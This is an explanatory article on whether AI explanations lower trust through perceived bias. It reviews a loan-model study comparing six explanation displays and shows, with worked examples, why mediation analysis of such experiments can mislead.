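# Testing whether AI explanations change trust through perceived bias: controlled online experiments and mediation analysis

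## What does it mean to say that an explanation changes trust through perceived bias?

Machine-learning models now help decide who gets a loan, a job or parole, and many of them are too complicated even for experts to follow. Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that builds tools to show people why a model produced a particular output. Researchers often test such a tool by asking whether people trust the model more after using it, and the results have been mixed. In some studies, the people who understand an explanation best trust the model least and also see more bias in it. The explanation may well have exposed the model's bias, and seeing that bias may well have lowered their trust. These are two causal claims, and a correlation among users is not enough to establish them.

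### One loan decision

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, trained a model to recommend whether to grant a loan based on the applicant's age, education, occupation, weekly working hours and sex. On test data, the model recommended loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women.

Suppose a woman applies, the model recommends refusal, and a user sees the recommendation next to a chart with one bar for each input. In a common type of chart the bars add up. They start from a base value, each bar pushes the predicted chance of approval up or down, and the total is the model's output. With invented numbers: a base of 0.30, then +0.10 for education, +0.05 for working hours, +0.02 for age, −0.04 for occupation and −0.25 for sex gives 0.18, and the model recommends refusal. A man with the same education, hours, age and job might get +0.15 for sex, which takes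 him to 0.58 and a loan. The user looks at the longest bar, concludes that the model marks women down for being women, and says she would not want it deciding her own application. (Kaufman and colleagues showed their participants a real pair of this kind, a man and a woman who matched on every input except sex and received opposite recommendations.)

The chart is the *explanation*, a display or text that shows a user which inputs drove the model's output, and how. *Comprehension* is how accurately the user can answer questions about what the model did and why. Kaufman and colleagues asked whether the model would approve the loan, which input had the most predictive power, and which inputs pushed towards yes or no, then counted the correct answers. A person could answer every question correctly without forming a view on whether the model is fair.

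*Actual bias* is a measured difference in how the model treats groups. It can be measured in several ways, which can conflict. One simple measure is the women's approval rate divided by the men's. US anti-discrimination law treats a ratio below four fifths as evidence of adverse impact (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023, *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*). The loan model's ratio is about 0.06. *Perceived bias* is how unfair or discriminatory a person judges the model to be, whatever the ratio.

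*Trust* here means a person's stated belief that the model is accurate, together with a willingness to depend on it. *Reliance* means following the model's advice in practice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, draw the line between an attitude and an observable behaviour, and they note that people may have to rely on a system they do not much trust. A loan officer whose employer insists on the software is in that position. Goyal and colleagues found a less comfortable split in their own loan experiment. Participants who saw a chart with a bar for gender were better at recognising that the model was unfair than participants who saw its predictions alone, and yet they approved fewer of the women. So a drop in what people say about a model is no guarantee of a change in what they do with it. (How well questionnaires capture trust at all is a separate dispute.)

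### Bias that people miss, and bias that is not there

It would be convenient if perceived bias were just actual bias with some noise added. The evidence is against this, in both directions.

Goyal and colleagues ran a second version of their experiment in which the applicants' profiles left out gender and listed a university instead, sometimes a women's college. In the cases that participants saw, the model still approved women at about two thirds of the men's rate. The chart correctly showed how much the university counted, but users had to make the link from college to gender themselves. Participants with the chart rated the model no less fair than participants without it.

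Some participants made the opposite error with the loan model. Kaufman and colleagues trained a second version under a constraint that kept approval rates nearly equal between men and women and between older and younger applicants. Some participants called this version discriminatory too, which the researchers attributed to the mere presence of sex and age among the inputs. The presence of such inputs is a poor guide to outcomes. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, point to real cases in which a model that uses race or gender leaves Black people or women better off. According to the review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), respondents in one study generally disliked the use of race and gender in a tool for pretrial decisions, but their support rose substantially once they heard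 that these inputs could lead to better outcomes for minority groups.

A user's existing beliefs therefore matter a good deal. In *Explaining Models* (2019), some participants read that a defendant would have received a better prediction had he been white. The statement lowered perceived fairness only among people who already thought it unfair to use race. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) asked 85 people to rate cancer-detection systems that served two racial groups. Participants preferred systems that were equally accurate for both groups when they had no information about how separate models performed on each group, or when those models performed equally well. When the separate models performed differently, participants often rated a joint system that kept the gap as fairer. The study recruited mostly through an engineering department,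 graduate dormitories and data-science groups, so the general public may judge differently. Still, the result fits the others in that people respond to what they think caused a gap as well as to the gap itself.

The bar for sex in the loan chart does not determine whether the user perceives bias. Perceived bias is a belief that the chart may or may not change, so any study of it has to measure the belief itself.

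### Three claims

People who say that "the explanation made her trust the model less by revealing its bias" are asserting three things:

- The chart lowered her trust, compared with what it would have been without the chart or with a different one.
- The chart raised the bias she perceives.
- Her trust fell because she came to perceive more bias. Had the chart left her view of the model's bias where it was, her trust would have fallen less or stayed put.

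The claim can be drawn as three boxes connected by arrows. The first box is the *treatment*, which the experimenter varies, and here it is the chart. The last box is the outcome, trust. Between them is the *mediator*, a variable that the treatment changes and that in turn changes the outcome. Here, the mediator is perceived bias. One arrow runs from the chart to perceived bias and another from perceived bias to trust. A third runs directly from the chart to trust and covers every other way the chart could affect trust. For example, people might be irritated by a cluttered chart or impressed by a slick one. A clear chart might also show that the model has no information about an applicant's credit history, so the user expects it to make mistakes without thinking about discrimination at all.

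The claim about trust and the claim about perceived bias can each be true without the other. The chart could lower trust directly while perceived bias stays the same. Or it could raise perceived bias but leave trust unchanged on average, because the users who now see discrimination also find the model more competent than they expected. The third claim, that the chart changes trust through perceived bias, requires the chart to change perceived bias and that change to affect trust in the same people.

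### Why a correlation among users settles none of them

Suppose a researcher shows the chart to 200 people, asks each of them about bias and trust, and finds that those who perceive more bias trust the model less. This doesn't show whether the chart changed either rating, because everyone saw it and there are no ratings made without it for comparison. Comparing people who chose to open the chart with people who skipped it would not help much, since suspicious users may be more likely to open it.

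Other factors could also explain the link between the two ratings. In the pilot study reported in *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021), ratings of a procedure's fairness and of the decision-maker's trustworthiness correlated at 0.78, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Participants who knew more about AI also tended to rate both higher. A background trait like this can make two ratings correlate when neither affects the other. Self-interest may do the same. Kaufman and colleagues found that people trusted the loan model more, and saw less bias in it, when they expected it to give them a loan or agreed that it should refuse them. Distrust could also lead people to perceive bias, since someone who distrusts software in general may look for reasons and settle on the bar for sex.

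### What random assignment adds

The standard remedy is to assign each participant at random to one *arm* of the experiment, a group whose members all get the same treatment. The arms will then be alike on average in AI knowledge, suspicion, self-interest and every other trait, including those nobody thought to measure. If average trust or average perceived bias differs between the arms by more than chance would produce, the difference is an effect of the treatment.

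In an experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues, participants read 14 short biographies and guessed, with a recommendation from an AI model, whether each person was a professor or a teacher. One group saw no explanation. A second group saw highlights on words relevant to the job, such as "research", and a third saw highlights on words associated with gender, such as pronouns. The researchers had trained two models on separate vocabularies and picked biographies on which the two agreed, so every group received the same recommendations. The 600 participants came from Prolific, an *online panel*, which is a pool of people recruited through a website and paid to take part in studies. Panels make it quick and cheap to fill several groups, but their members are volunteers, not a random sample of the public.

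On a scale from 1 (unfair) to 5 (fair), the average rating was 3.53 with job-relevant words and 2.54 with gendered words. Studies often report such gaps as *Cohen's d*, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their mean). Here d is 0.99 divided by about 0.92, or roughly 1.1. Kaufman and colleagues describe a d of 0.22 as small, 0.68 as medium and 1.26 as large.

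Because participants were randomly assigned to arms and the recommendations were the same in each, the highlighted words must have caused the gap in perceived fairness. Participants who saw gendered words also overrode the AI more often than those who saw job-relevant words, so the explanation affected reliance too. The study did not measure trust. Schoeffer and colleagues found that participants with the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52% of recommendations, against 31% among those with the highest. This is consistent with people overriding the AI because they thought it unfair, but it is again a correlation among users, since nobody assigned participants a level of perceived fairness. Participants also rated fairness after finishing the task, so overriding the AI may have led them to rate it as unfair.

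Finding in randomised experiments that an explanation raises perceived bias and lowers trust does not establish that it lowers trust through perceived bias. Suppose 100 users see the loan chart. Thirty notice the bar for sex and judge the model more biased, but trust it as much as before because they think a lender only needs good predictions. Another thirty ignore that bar but notice that credit history is missing, and they trust the model less. The other forty do not react. An experiment would correctly find that the chart raised average perceived bias and lowered average trust, even though nobody lost trust because of perceived bias.

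This problem is general because experimenters randomise the treatment but not the mechanism, as EGAP's guide for experimenters, *10 Things to Know About Mechanisms*, explains. *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* (Blackwell, Ma and Opacic, 2024) proves for the simplest case, where treatment, mediator and outcome are each yes or no, that randomising the treatment alone never reveals even whether the effect through the mediator is positive or negative. An experimenter can try to manipulate perceived bias directly, but this is hard to do. *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (2010), a paper for psychologists, warns that even experiments cannot overcome some of the threats specific to claims about mediators.

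### Why the pathway matters

How an explanation changes trust matters because the same change can be good or bad. Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, argues that a good explanation should lower trust when the user initially trusted the model more than it deserved. If the loan chart makes people wary because they have noticed that the model approves 1.4% of women, the chart is working and the model needs fixing, but if they are wary because they can't read the chart, the chart needs redrawing.

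A rise in trust needs the same scrutiny. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicts that every Black man will fail the bar exam and that everyone else will pass. It is right 93.7% of the time, slightly less often than a rule that passes everybody. All participants saw the candidate's profile and the prediction. One group also saw accuracy statistics, and another saw those statistics plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. The added information was accurate but didn't help participants judge fairness. Average trust on the researchers' scale was 16.8 in the group shown the least information and 25.3 in the group shown the most. Average agreement that the model was fair across races was 3.9 out of 7 in the first of these groups and 4.8 in the second.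 The study had only 83 participants, and the differences in ratings of gender bias and of bias in general could be due to chance, so it leaves open whether people trusted the model more because they saw less bias. Still, a designer who looked only at the trust scores would have picked the most misleading display.

Knowing why an explanation changes trust also helps predict its effect with a different model. If trust in the loan model falls because users detect its bias, showing the same chart with a fair model should barely reduce trust. If users are simply put off by the chart, trust should fall for both models.

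## What did a correlational comparison of six explanation displays find?

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* began as a comparison of chart designs. Six groups of people saw the same biased loan model, each through a different kind of explanation, and Kaufman and colleagues examined how comprehension, perceived bias and trust were correlated. People who understood the model better tended to trust it less, and in a mediation analysis, perceived bias accounted for almost all of this link. The researchers then tested the causal claim in three follow-up experiments.

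### One model, seven cases, six displays

Kaufman and colleagues trained the loan model on census data covering 48,842 people. The data records incomes but no loans, so they turned predictions of income into loan recommendations. On that basis, 31% of the men in the data and 11% of the women qualify for a loan. The model was trained without any fairness constraint, and it exaggerated this imbalance. It approved women at about a seventeenth of the men's rate, compared with about a third in the data. The model adds up the outputs of a large number of small decision trees, and nobody could follow it by reading it.

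The researchers recruited 75 people per display from Prolific. After they removed those who failed attention checks or skipped questions, 438 of the 450 remained. They recruited men and women in equal numbers because earlier work suggested that gender affects how people react to a biased model. Across the whole project, 608 of 818 participants had no knowledge of machine learning or called themselves beginners. Each group learned to read its display in a short tutorial, which used a toy model that decides whether to wear a coat. Participants then worked through seven loan cases: three men, three women, and the matched pair of a man and a woman who received opposite recommendations.

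The six displays were:

- A SHAP waterfall plot, which is the chart of added-up bars from the loan example, stacked from the least to the most important input.
- A SHAP force plot, which puts the same numbers along a single horizontal bar, with red sections for inputs that raise the prediction and blue sections for inputs that lower it.
- ELI5, a table with a number for each input, running from green rows at the top (inputs in favour of a loan) to red rows at the bottom (inputs against).
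- LIME, which makes slightly altered copies of the applicant, fits a simple linear formula to the model's outputs for those copies, and draws the formula's weights as bars pointing left or right. It adds a bar chart of the predicted probabilities and a table of the applicant's details.
- Ceteris-Paribus profiles (the Latin means "other things equal"), a set of small graphs, one per input, showing how the prediction would change if that input alone changed.
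- Anchors, which gives an if-then rule. An invented example would be "if the applicant is a woman and works under 40 hours, the model refuses", along with how often the rule holds and some applicants who do and do not fit it.

These tools calculate the importance of inputs in different ways and can give different results for the same applicant. Kaufman and colleagues therefore gave all six displays the same ranking of inputs and the same contribution values, so that the displays would differ in appearance but not in the underlying results.

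Even so, the displays differ in many ways at once, so a designer who learns that LIME beats Anchors does not know which part of LIME to copy. To separate these differences, the researchers built a taxonomy that describes 26 displays from 20 tools by 27 yes-or-no design features, such as whether colour shows the direction of an input's influence, whether the display prints the size of that influence as a number, and whether it includes other example applicants. The taxonomy helped them pick six displays that cover most of the features, and an experimenter could later switch individual features on or off.

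### The scores

Comprehension is the number of correct answers across the seven cases. The perceived bias score adds up the answers to four yes-or-no questions per case, and the trust score adds up five ratings per case, both across all seven cases. The scores have different scales, so a point of trust is not comparable with a point of perceived bias.

| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
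| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-Paribus | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

All three scores showed statistically significant differences between displays, although the evidence is much stronger for comprehension (p < 0.001) than for trust (p = 0.03). Comprehension differed mainly between the four displays that state each input's influence directly, which averaged 39.0, and the two that leave users to infer it, which averaged 23.5.

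This gap partly reflects the choice of questions. Of the 41.2 points that LIME users scored on average, 27.8 came from identifying which inputs pushed towards yes or no. A bar chart shows this directly, but if-then rules are not designed to. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), which introduced the if-then rules called anchors, reports a user study that tested whether people could predict what the model would do with new cases. People with anchors did so more accurately and with less effort than people with linear explanations like LIME's. Ceteris-Paribus profiles also show how sensitive a prediction is to small changes in an input, which SHAP and LIME do not, as the textbook chapter *Ceteris Paribus Plots* points out. So "low comprehension" here means a low score on questions about which inputs mattered and in which direction. Kaufman and colleagues concede that other questions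 might suit the Ceteris-Paribus display better.

The displays' ranking by perceived bias is the exact reverse of their ranking by trust. Comprehension matches these rankings less closely. The two SHAP plots contain the same numbers and produced nearly the same comprehension, yet users of the force plot perceived 2.4 points more bias and reported 6.2 points less trust. Perhaps the force plot's single bar makes the contribution of sex harder to overlook. But with about 73 people per group, the force plot group may also have included a few more sceptics, who would have perceived more bias and reported less trust whatever chart they saw.

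### Understanding more and trusting less

Across all participants, comprehension and trust correlated at −0.28, so people who understood the model better tended to trust it less. The relationship was weak. Differences in comprehension account for about 8% of the variation in trust (the square of the correlation), and many people understood the model well and still trusted it. Kaufman and colleagues also asked people how well they thought they had understood. These self-ratings correlated with their actual scores at only 0.33, so a study that relied on self-ratings could have reached quite different results.

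Understanding a model does not always lower trust in it. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and Festor, 2026) tested counterfactual explanations, which tell users what change to the inputs would have changed the output. Explanations that gave a range of values for the change increased both understanding and what the researchers call demonstrated trust more than importance scores or no explanation did. In the loan study, by contrast, people who understood the model had learned something bad about it.

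Kaufman and colleagues call the negative relationship surprising, and they looked for its cause after finding it. Agler and De Boeck (2017), in *On the Interpretation and Use of Mediation*, are wary of searching for mediators this way when there is no overall relationship to explain, because a researcher who keeps trying mediators will eventually find one by chance. Here there was an overall relationship, so the search was reasonable, but its result is better treated as a hypothesis for the later experiments to test.

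### The mediation calculation

The standard method, which goes back to the 1980s, fits straight lines to the data. Call comprehension X, perceived bias M (for mediator) and trust Y. Leaving out the constants and the error terms, the equations that Agler and De Boeck set out are:

- M = aX
- Y = c′X + bM
- Y = cX

The coefficient a is how much perceived bias rises, on average, with each extra point of comprehension. The coefficient b is how much trust changes with each extra point of perceived bias, among people with the same comprehension score. The direct path, c′, is how much trust changes with each extra point of comprehension, among people who perceive the same amount of bias. The last equation leaves out perceived bias, so c is the total relationship between comprehension and trust.

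Substituting aX for M in the middle equation gives Y = c′X + baX, or Y = (c′ + ab)X. The total relationship is therefore the sum of a direct part, c′, and an indirect part, ab. The indirect part is a product because it has two steps. A one-point increase in comprehension goes with a change of a points in perceived bias, and each one-point increase in perceived bias goes with a change of b points in trust.

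Kaufman and colleagues estimated a at 0.27 and b at −2.35, both with p < 0.001. Their product is about −0.63. The direct path was 0.05 with p = 0.49, so an estimate at least that far from zero would occur about half the time if there were no direct relationship. The product and the direct path add up to a total of about −0.58.

It may help to compare two participants, one of whom scored ten points higher on comprehension:

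| Step | Calculation | Expected difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived bias | 10 × 0.27 | +2.7 |
| Trust, through perceived bias | 2.7 × −2.35 | −6.3 |
| Trust, directly | 10 × 0.05 | +0.5 |
| Trust, in total | −6.3 + 0.5 | −5.8 |

(It would be a mistake to conclude from −2.35 and 0.27 that the second step is nearly nine times as strong as the first. The coefficients are in different units, and trust scores are spread over a much wider range than perceived-bias scores.)

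The researchers read this as strong mediation because the negative relationship disappears once perceived bias is controlled for. Among people who perceive equal amounts of bias, those who understood the model better trust it no less than the others. If comprehension also lowered trust in some other way, for instance by showing people that the model ignores credit history, c′ should be negative. Noisy data are unlikely to be hiding a large negative effect here, because an estimate of 0.05 with a p-value of 0.49 implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.09 to 0.19, which is far from −0.58.

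Some researchers report the share of the total effect that a mediator accounts for, which here is −0.63 divided by −0.58, or 109%. The figure exceeds 100% because the direct effect is slightly positive and cancels a little of the negative indirect effect. Since the direct effect could easily be zero, the data only allow us to say that the mediator accounts for about all of the total effect.

The result is fairly solid as a description of how the three scores are related, but the word "effect" is harder to justify. Regression software labels these coefficients "direct effect" and "indirect effect" whether or not the relationships are causal, and the arithmetic would be the same if causation ran in the opposite direction.

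### People who expect to get the loan

Trust correlated more strongly with expecting a loan than with comprehension. In each case, Kaufman and colleagues also asked participants whether the model would probably give them a loan, and whether it would refuse them and be right to do so. They call either belief *behavioural alignment*. Participants expected a loan in 52% of cases and a justified refusal in another 34%. Trust was 3.72 points higher when they expected a loan than when they did not, and 1.54 points higher when they expected a justified refusal than when they did not.

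Across the two beliefs combined, alignment was associated with much higher trust (d = 1.26) and much lower perceived bias (d = −0.98). By the usual conversion, the correlation between comprehension and trust is equivalent to a d of about −0.6. The comparison is loose because alignment varies from case to case, while comprehension is scored per person. Still, it suggests that what people expect from the model for themselves matters at least as much as how well they understand it.

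Other studies found similar results. Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues (2023), in *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?*, had more than 1,300 people choose between two models that would invest money. In one pairing, a fair model returned 50% to everyone, while the other returned 40% to men and 80% to women, a higher average. Some participants avoided the biased model, some looked only at the average, and some preferred whichever model had favoured people like them. Wang (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, found in an online experiment that people rated an algorithm as fairer when its prediction went their way. This effect was larger than the drop in ratings when the algorithm was described as very biased against particular groups.

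I would be careful with the size of the alignment figures, though.

About 14% of cases fall outside both groups, assuming nobody gave contradictory answers. In most of these, the participant expected the model to refuse them wrongly. Expecting that is close to calling the model inaccurate or unfair, so a large gap in trust is not surprising.

### Nobody assigned comprehension

The claim is that an explanation changes trust through perceived bias, but the mediation model starts with comprehension, which Kaufman and colleagues measured rather than assigned. Even the first path (a), from comprehension to perceived bias, is therefore a correlation. The effect could also run the other way, since a person who already suspects the AI model of sexism may study the chart harder and score higher on comprehension.

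Comprehension varied partly because some displays were easier to read and partly because some people read the same display better than others did. The mediation model pools these two kinds of variation without adjusting for display, but the average scores in the table allow a rough separation. A straight line through the six display averages rises by only about 0.17 points of perceived bias per point of comprehension. The published slope of 0.27 blends that slope with the one among people who saw the same display, so the second slope must be steeper than 0.27. Much of the estimated link between comprehension and perceived bias therefore reflects differences between people who saw the same display, which the choice of display did not produce.

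The comparison between displays is closer to an experiment, since the researchers decided what each group saw, but the paper describes six separate surveys and does not mention randomly assigning people to them. If the groups were alike, the differences in the table are effects of the displays. Even then, they would not show that comprehension affects trust, because a Ceteris-Paribus profile differs from a LIME chart in its layout, its complexity and the kind of information it gives, and any of these might change trust without changing what people understand. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their study cannot establish causality.

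## Why can a mediation model fitted to such data mislead?

Suppose a researcher repeats the loan study but randomly assigns half the users to see the bar chart and the other half to see the small line graphs (the Ceteris-Paribus profiles). The researcher then asks everyone about bias and trust, and fits the same equations with the assigned explanation in place of comprehension. Random assignment lets the researcher estimate the chart's total effect on trust. But the estimated indirect effect through perceived bias can still have the wrong size or sign, or appear when there is no such effect.

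### Two charts, one user

The difficulty starts with the definition of an indirect effect. Statisticians define it using *potential outcomes*, the values that a variable would take for the same person under different treatments. *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) gives the following definitions. Let T be 1 if a user sees the bar chart and 0 if she sees the line graphs. M(1) is the bias she would perceive after seeing the bar chart, and M(0) is the bias she would perceive after seeing the line graphs. Y(t, m) is the trust she would report after seeing chart t and perceiving an amount m of bias.

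Putting these together gives four quantities for one user, here called Ana, with invented trust scores out of 100:

| Quantity | Ana's trust if she saw... | Score | Who can observe it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Y(1, M(1)) | the bar chart, and perceived the bias it leads her to perceive | 40 | Anyone who shows her the bar chart |
| Y(0, M(0)) | the line graphs, and perceived the bias they lead her to perceive | 60 | Anyone who shows her the line graphs |
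| Y(1, M(0)) | the bar chart, but perceived only as much bias as the line graphs would have led her to | 52 | Nobody |
| Y(0, M(1)) | the line graphs, but perceived as much bias as the bar chart would have led her to | 50 | Nobody |

The total effect of the bar chart on Ana is Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)), or 40 − 60 = −20. For the indirect effect, she sees the bar chart in both terms and only her perceived bias changes, which gives Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)), or 40 − 52 = −12. For the direct effect, her perceived bias stays at the level the line graphs would produce and only the chart changes, which gives Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)), or 52 − 60 = −8. The two effects add up to the total of −20.

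We could equally well keep showing her the line graphs, which makes the indirect effect 50 − 60 = −10 and the direct effect 40 − 50 = −10. The two versions differ whenever perceived bias affects trust more under one chart than under the other. The straight-line equations assume its effect is the same under both charts, so they give only one figure for each of the direct and indirect effects.

Ana sees only one chart, but random assignment makes up for this because people like her see the other. However, no group reveals Y(1, M(0)), the trust people would have if they saw the bar chart but perceived as much bias as they would have with the other chart. Everyone who sees the bar chart perceives the bias that chart leads them to perceive, so a larger sample doesn't help.

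### What randomising the chart leaves open

To get a number for Y(1, M(0)), a researcher has to borrow it from other users, and the licence to borrow is an assumption called *sequential ignorability*. Imai, Keele and colleagues (2011), in *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality*, write it in two lines, where ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", the bar means "among people who share", and X stands for traits measured before anyone saw a chart:

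- {Y(t′, m), M(t)} ⊥ T | X
- Y(t′, m) ⊥ M(t) | T = t, X

The line about T means that the people who got the bar chart do not differ from those who got the line graphs in how they would react to either chart, which random assignment guarantees. The line about M(t) means that, among people who saw the same chart and have the same measured traits, how much bias a person perceives is unrelated to how much they would trust the model at any given level of perceived bias. This would hold if the researcher had also assigned perceived bias at random, but the researcher randomized only the charts. Ohnishi and Li (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis for causal mediation*, remark that study designs rarely support this condition, and Imai, Keele and colleagues point out that no data can refute it.

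A yes-or-no version shows how much work the assumption does. Imagine 100 users per arm:

| | Perceive bias | Of these, trust the model | Perceive no bias | Of these, trust the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bar chart | 60 | 15 | 40 | 30 |
| Line graphs | 30 | 10 | 70 | 55 |

The bar chart cuts trust from 65% to 45%. Among users who see it, 25% of those who perceive bias trust the model, compared with 75% of those who do not. Under sequential ignorability, we can use these rates to calculate what trust would have been with the bar chart if only 30 users in 100 had perceived bias, as with the line graphs. The result is 0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 75% = 60%. The indirect effect is therefore 45 − 60 = −15 percentage points, and the direct effect is 60 − 65 = −5 points. Perceived bias seems to account for three quarters of the drop.

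Imai and colleagues derived the narrowest range that the data guarantee for the indirect effect when we drop the assumption and rely only on the coin flip. Their formula applies when the mediator and the outcome are both yes-or-no variables, and for the table above it gives −55 to +45 points. The range is this wide because the table doesn't constrain the unobservable trust level of 60%, which could have been anything from 0% to 100%.

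Other data can give a narrower range for the indirect effect, but Imai and colleagues show that the range always includes zero, however strongly perceived bias and trust correlate. Any table of this kind could arise if each user's trust after a given chart were fixed, whatever bias she perceived, and the distrustful users happened to perceive more bias. The indirect effect would then be exactly zero.

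Imai and colleagues illustrate the range with an experiment by Brader, Valentino and Suhay, in which some participants read a negative news story about immigration with a picture of a Latino man. That group had higher anxiety (60% versus 33%) and more opposition to immigration (82% versus 64%). In a simulated population that matches these figures, the effect through anxiety is guaranteed to lie between −0.175 and 0.825 with the treatment held at the negative story, and between −0.642 and 0.359 with it held at the other stories.

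### A hidden suspicion of algorithms

It may seem that these bounds only reflect a statistician's refusal to assume anything, and that in practice the regression will be roughly right. Here is a case where it is completely wrong. Suppose people differ in a general suspicion of algorithms, U, that nobody measures. The experimenter randomises the chart T, and the true process is:

- Perceived bias = 0.5T + U + noise
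- Trust = −0.25T − U + noise

U and the two noise terms are independent, and each has a variance of 1. Perceived bias does not appear in the trust equation, so changing a user's perceived bias would not change her trust. The true indirect effect is therefore zero, and the chart's whole effect of −0.25 is direct.

Regressing perceived bias on the chart correctly gives a = 0.5, and regressing trust on the chart correctly gives c = −0.25. The error arises when the researcher adds perceived bias to the trust regression. Among users with the same chart, perceived bias has a variance of 2 (1 from suspicion, 1 from noise) and a covariance with trust of −1, all of it due to suspicion. The slope is the covariance divided by the variance, so b = −0.5. The estimated indirect effect is then 0.5 × −0.5 = −0.25 and the estimated direct effect is −0.25 − (−0.25) = 0, so the researcher reports complete mediation.

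A larger sample makes the problem worse, if anything. With 2,000 participants, the 95% interval for b would narrow to about −0.54 to −0.46, even though the true effect is zero.

The estimate of b is wrong because suspicion both lowers trust and raises perceived bias. The estimate of the direct effect is wrong too, even though a coin flip decided who saw which chart. Simonsohn (2022), in *Mediation Analysis is Counterintuitively Invalid*, explains why with two calculus students. Alexa's class has weekly quizzes, which make students study more, and Siri's does not. Knowing only this, you would expect Alexa to get the better grade. Then you learn that both studied for 28 hours. Siri did so without quizzes, so she probably likes mathematics more, and you would now expect her to do better. Among students who studied for the same time, having quizzes therefore predicts a lower grade.

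The same thing happens with the charts. Consider two users with equal perceived bias, one from each arm. The bar chart raised one user's perceived bias by half a point. The other user reached the same score without that increase. On average, half of this difference comes from suspicion, so she is a quarter of a point more suspicious and a quarter of a point less trusting. This exactly offsets the quarter point by which the bar chart lowered the first user's trust. The regression therefore shows no difference in trust between them, and the chart's estimated direct effect is zero.

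If the researcher had measured suspicion accurately before showing the charts and included it in both equations, b would correctly have been zero. If half the variance in the suspicion questionnaire's scores were noise, controlling for them would move b only from −0.5 to about −0.33, leaving a spurious indirect effect of −0.17. Controlling for attitudes to AI therefore provides some reassurance, but how much depends on how well a few questions measure those attitudes.

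Simonsohn thinks the problem probably affects the vast majority of published mediation analyses. Researchers pick a mediator because they expect it to correlate with the outcome, and if it does so inside the experiment, it probably does so outside it too, for reasons unrelated to the treatment. This seems very likely for perceived bias and trust. In almost any population, people who generally dislike automated decisions would probably both find them unfair and trust them less.

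### When trust colours perceived bias

Distrust may also come first, as when a user finds the bar chart off-putting and then calls the model unfair because she has already turned against it. Suppose the process runs entirely in this direction:

- Trust = −0.5T + noise
- Perceived bias = −1 × trust + noise

With noise variances of 1 again, the usual regressions give a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, so the estimated indirect effect is −0.25 out of a total effect of −0.5. Perceived bias therefore appears to mediate half of the chart's effect on trust, even though it mediates none of it.

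Swapping the two variables and comparing the fitted models cannot show which variable affects the other. With trust as the mediator and perceived bias as the outcome, the indirect effect is 100% of the total, which is correct for the process that generated these data. But a different process, with suitable noise, would give the same averages, variances and correlations. In that process, the chart raises perceived bias by 0.5, each point of perceived bias lowers trust by 0.5, and the chart directly lowers trust by another 0.25. Both models fit perfectly whichever process produced the data. Cintron and Thoemmes (2026), in *Revisiting Equivalent Structural Models Through the Mediation Models’ Markov Equivalence Class*, use this kind of equivalence to show how hard it is to interpret the three-variable model causally.

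Researchers disagree about whether to check a mediation model by swapping the mediator and the outcome. In *Mediation analysis revisited again*, Thoemmes and Lemmer (2019) warn that the causal assumptions behind mediation models often fail in practice, and they object to the swap because it is likely to yield equivalent models. *Response to Thoemmes and Lemmer 2019 regarding mediation analysis* accepts that the swap achieves little with survey data, but recommends it for experiments that measure the mediator after the outcome, where it may expose what the reply calls artificial mediation. Using the swap as a warning seems reasonable. If the reversed model also shows a large indirect effect, that reminds the researcher that the order is in doubt, though it can't show which order is right.

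Asking about bias before trust does little to establish which judgement came first, because a user can form an attitude to the model before answering any questions. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, participants answered the bias and trust questions after each of seven cases, so by the second case they had already rated their trust in the same model once.

### Other things the chart changes

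The chart itself can also create this problem by changing several beliefs at once. If the attentive users who notice the bar for sex also notice the missing credit history, then perceived bias and doubts about accuracy rise together. If the model includes only perceived bias, the estimated effect of perceived bias on trust will also include the effect of those doubts. Simonsohn considers this a flaw of nearly every published mediation analysis, and thinks researchers find it easier to grasp than the suspicion problem.

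Whether a researcher can fix this by measuring the rival belief and adding it to the equations depends on how the two beliefs are related. Imai, Keele and colleagues distinguish two cases. If the chart changes both beliefs but neither belief affects the other, the researcher can estimate the indirect effect through each one, assuming no hidden common causes remain. If the rival belief also changes perceived bias, sequential ignorability fails, even if the researcher has measured every relevant variable.

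Comprehension is a difficult rival of this latter sort. If it affects trust in ways other than through perceived bias, it is a common cause of perceived bias and trust, like suspicion, except that the chart changes it. Leaving comprehension out of the model distorts b, just as leaving out suspicion did, but including it creates a problem with how the indirect effect is defined.

For Ana, the missing quantity Y(1, M(0)) is her trust after seeing the bar chart, but with the bias she would have perceived after seeing the line graphs. It combines trust that reflects what she understood from the bar chart with perceived bias that reflects what she would have understood from the line graphs. To estimate it, we need to know how these two levels of comprehension are related in the same person. The people who gain most from the bar chart may be the ones the line graphs confuse, or good chart readers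 may do well with both. Each user sees only one kind of chart, so we can't tell from the data how the two are related.

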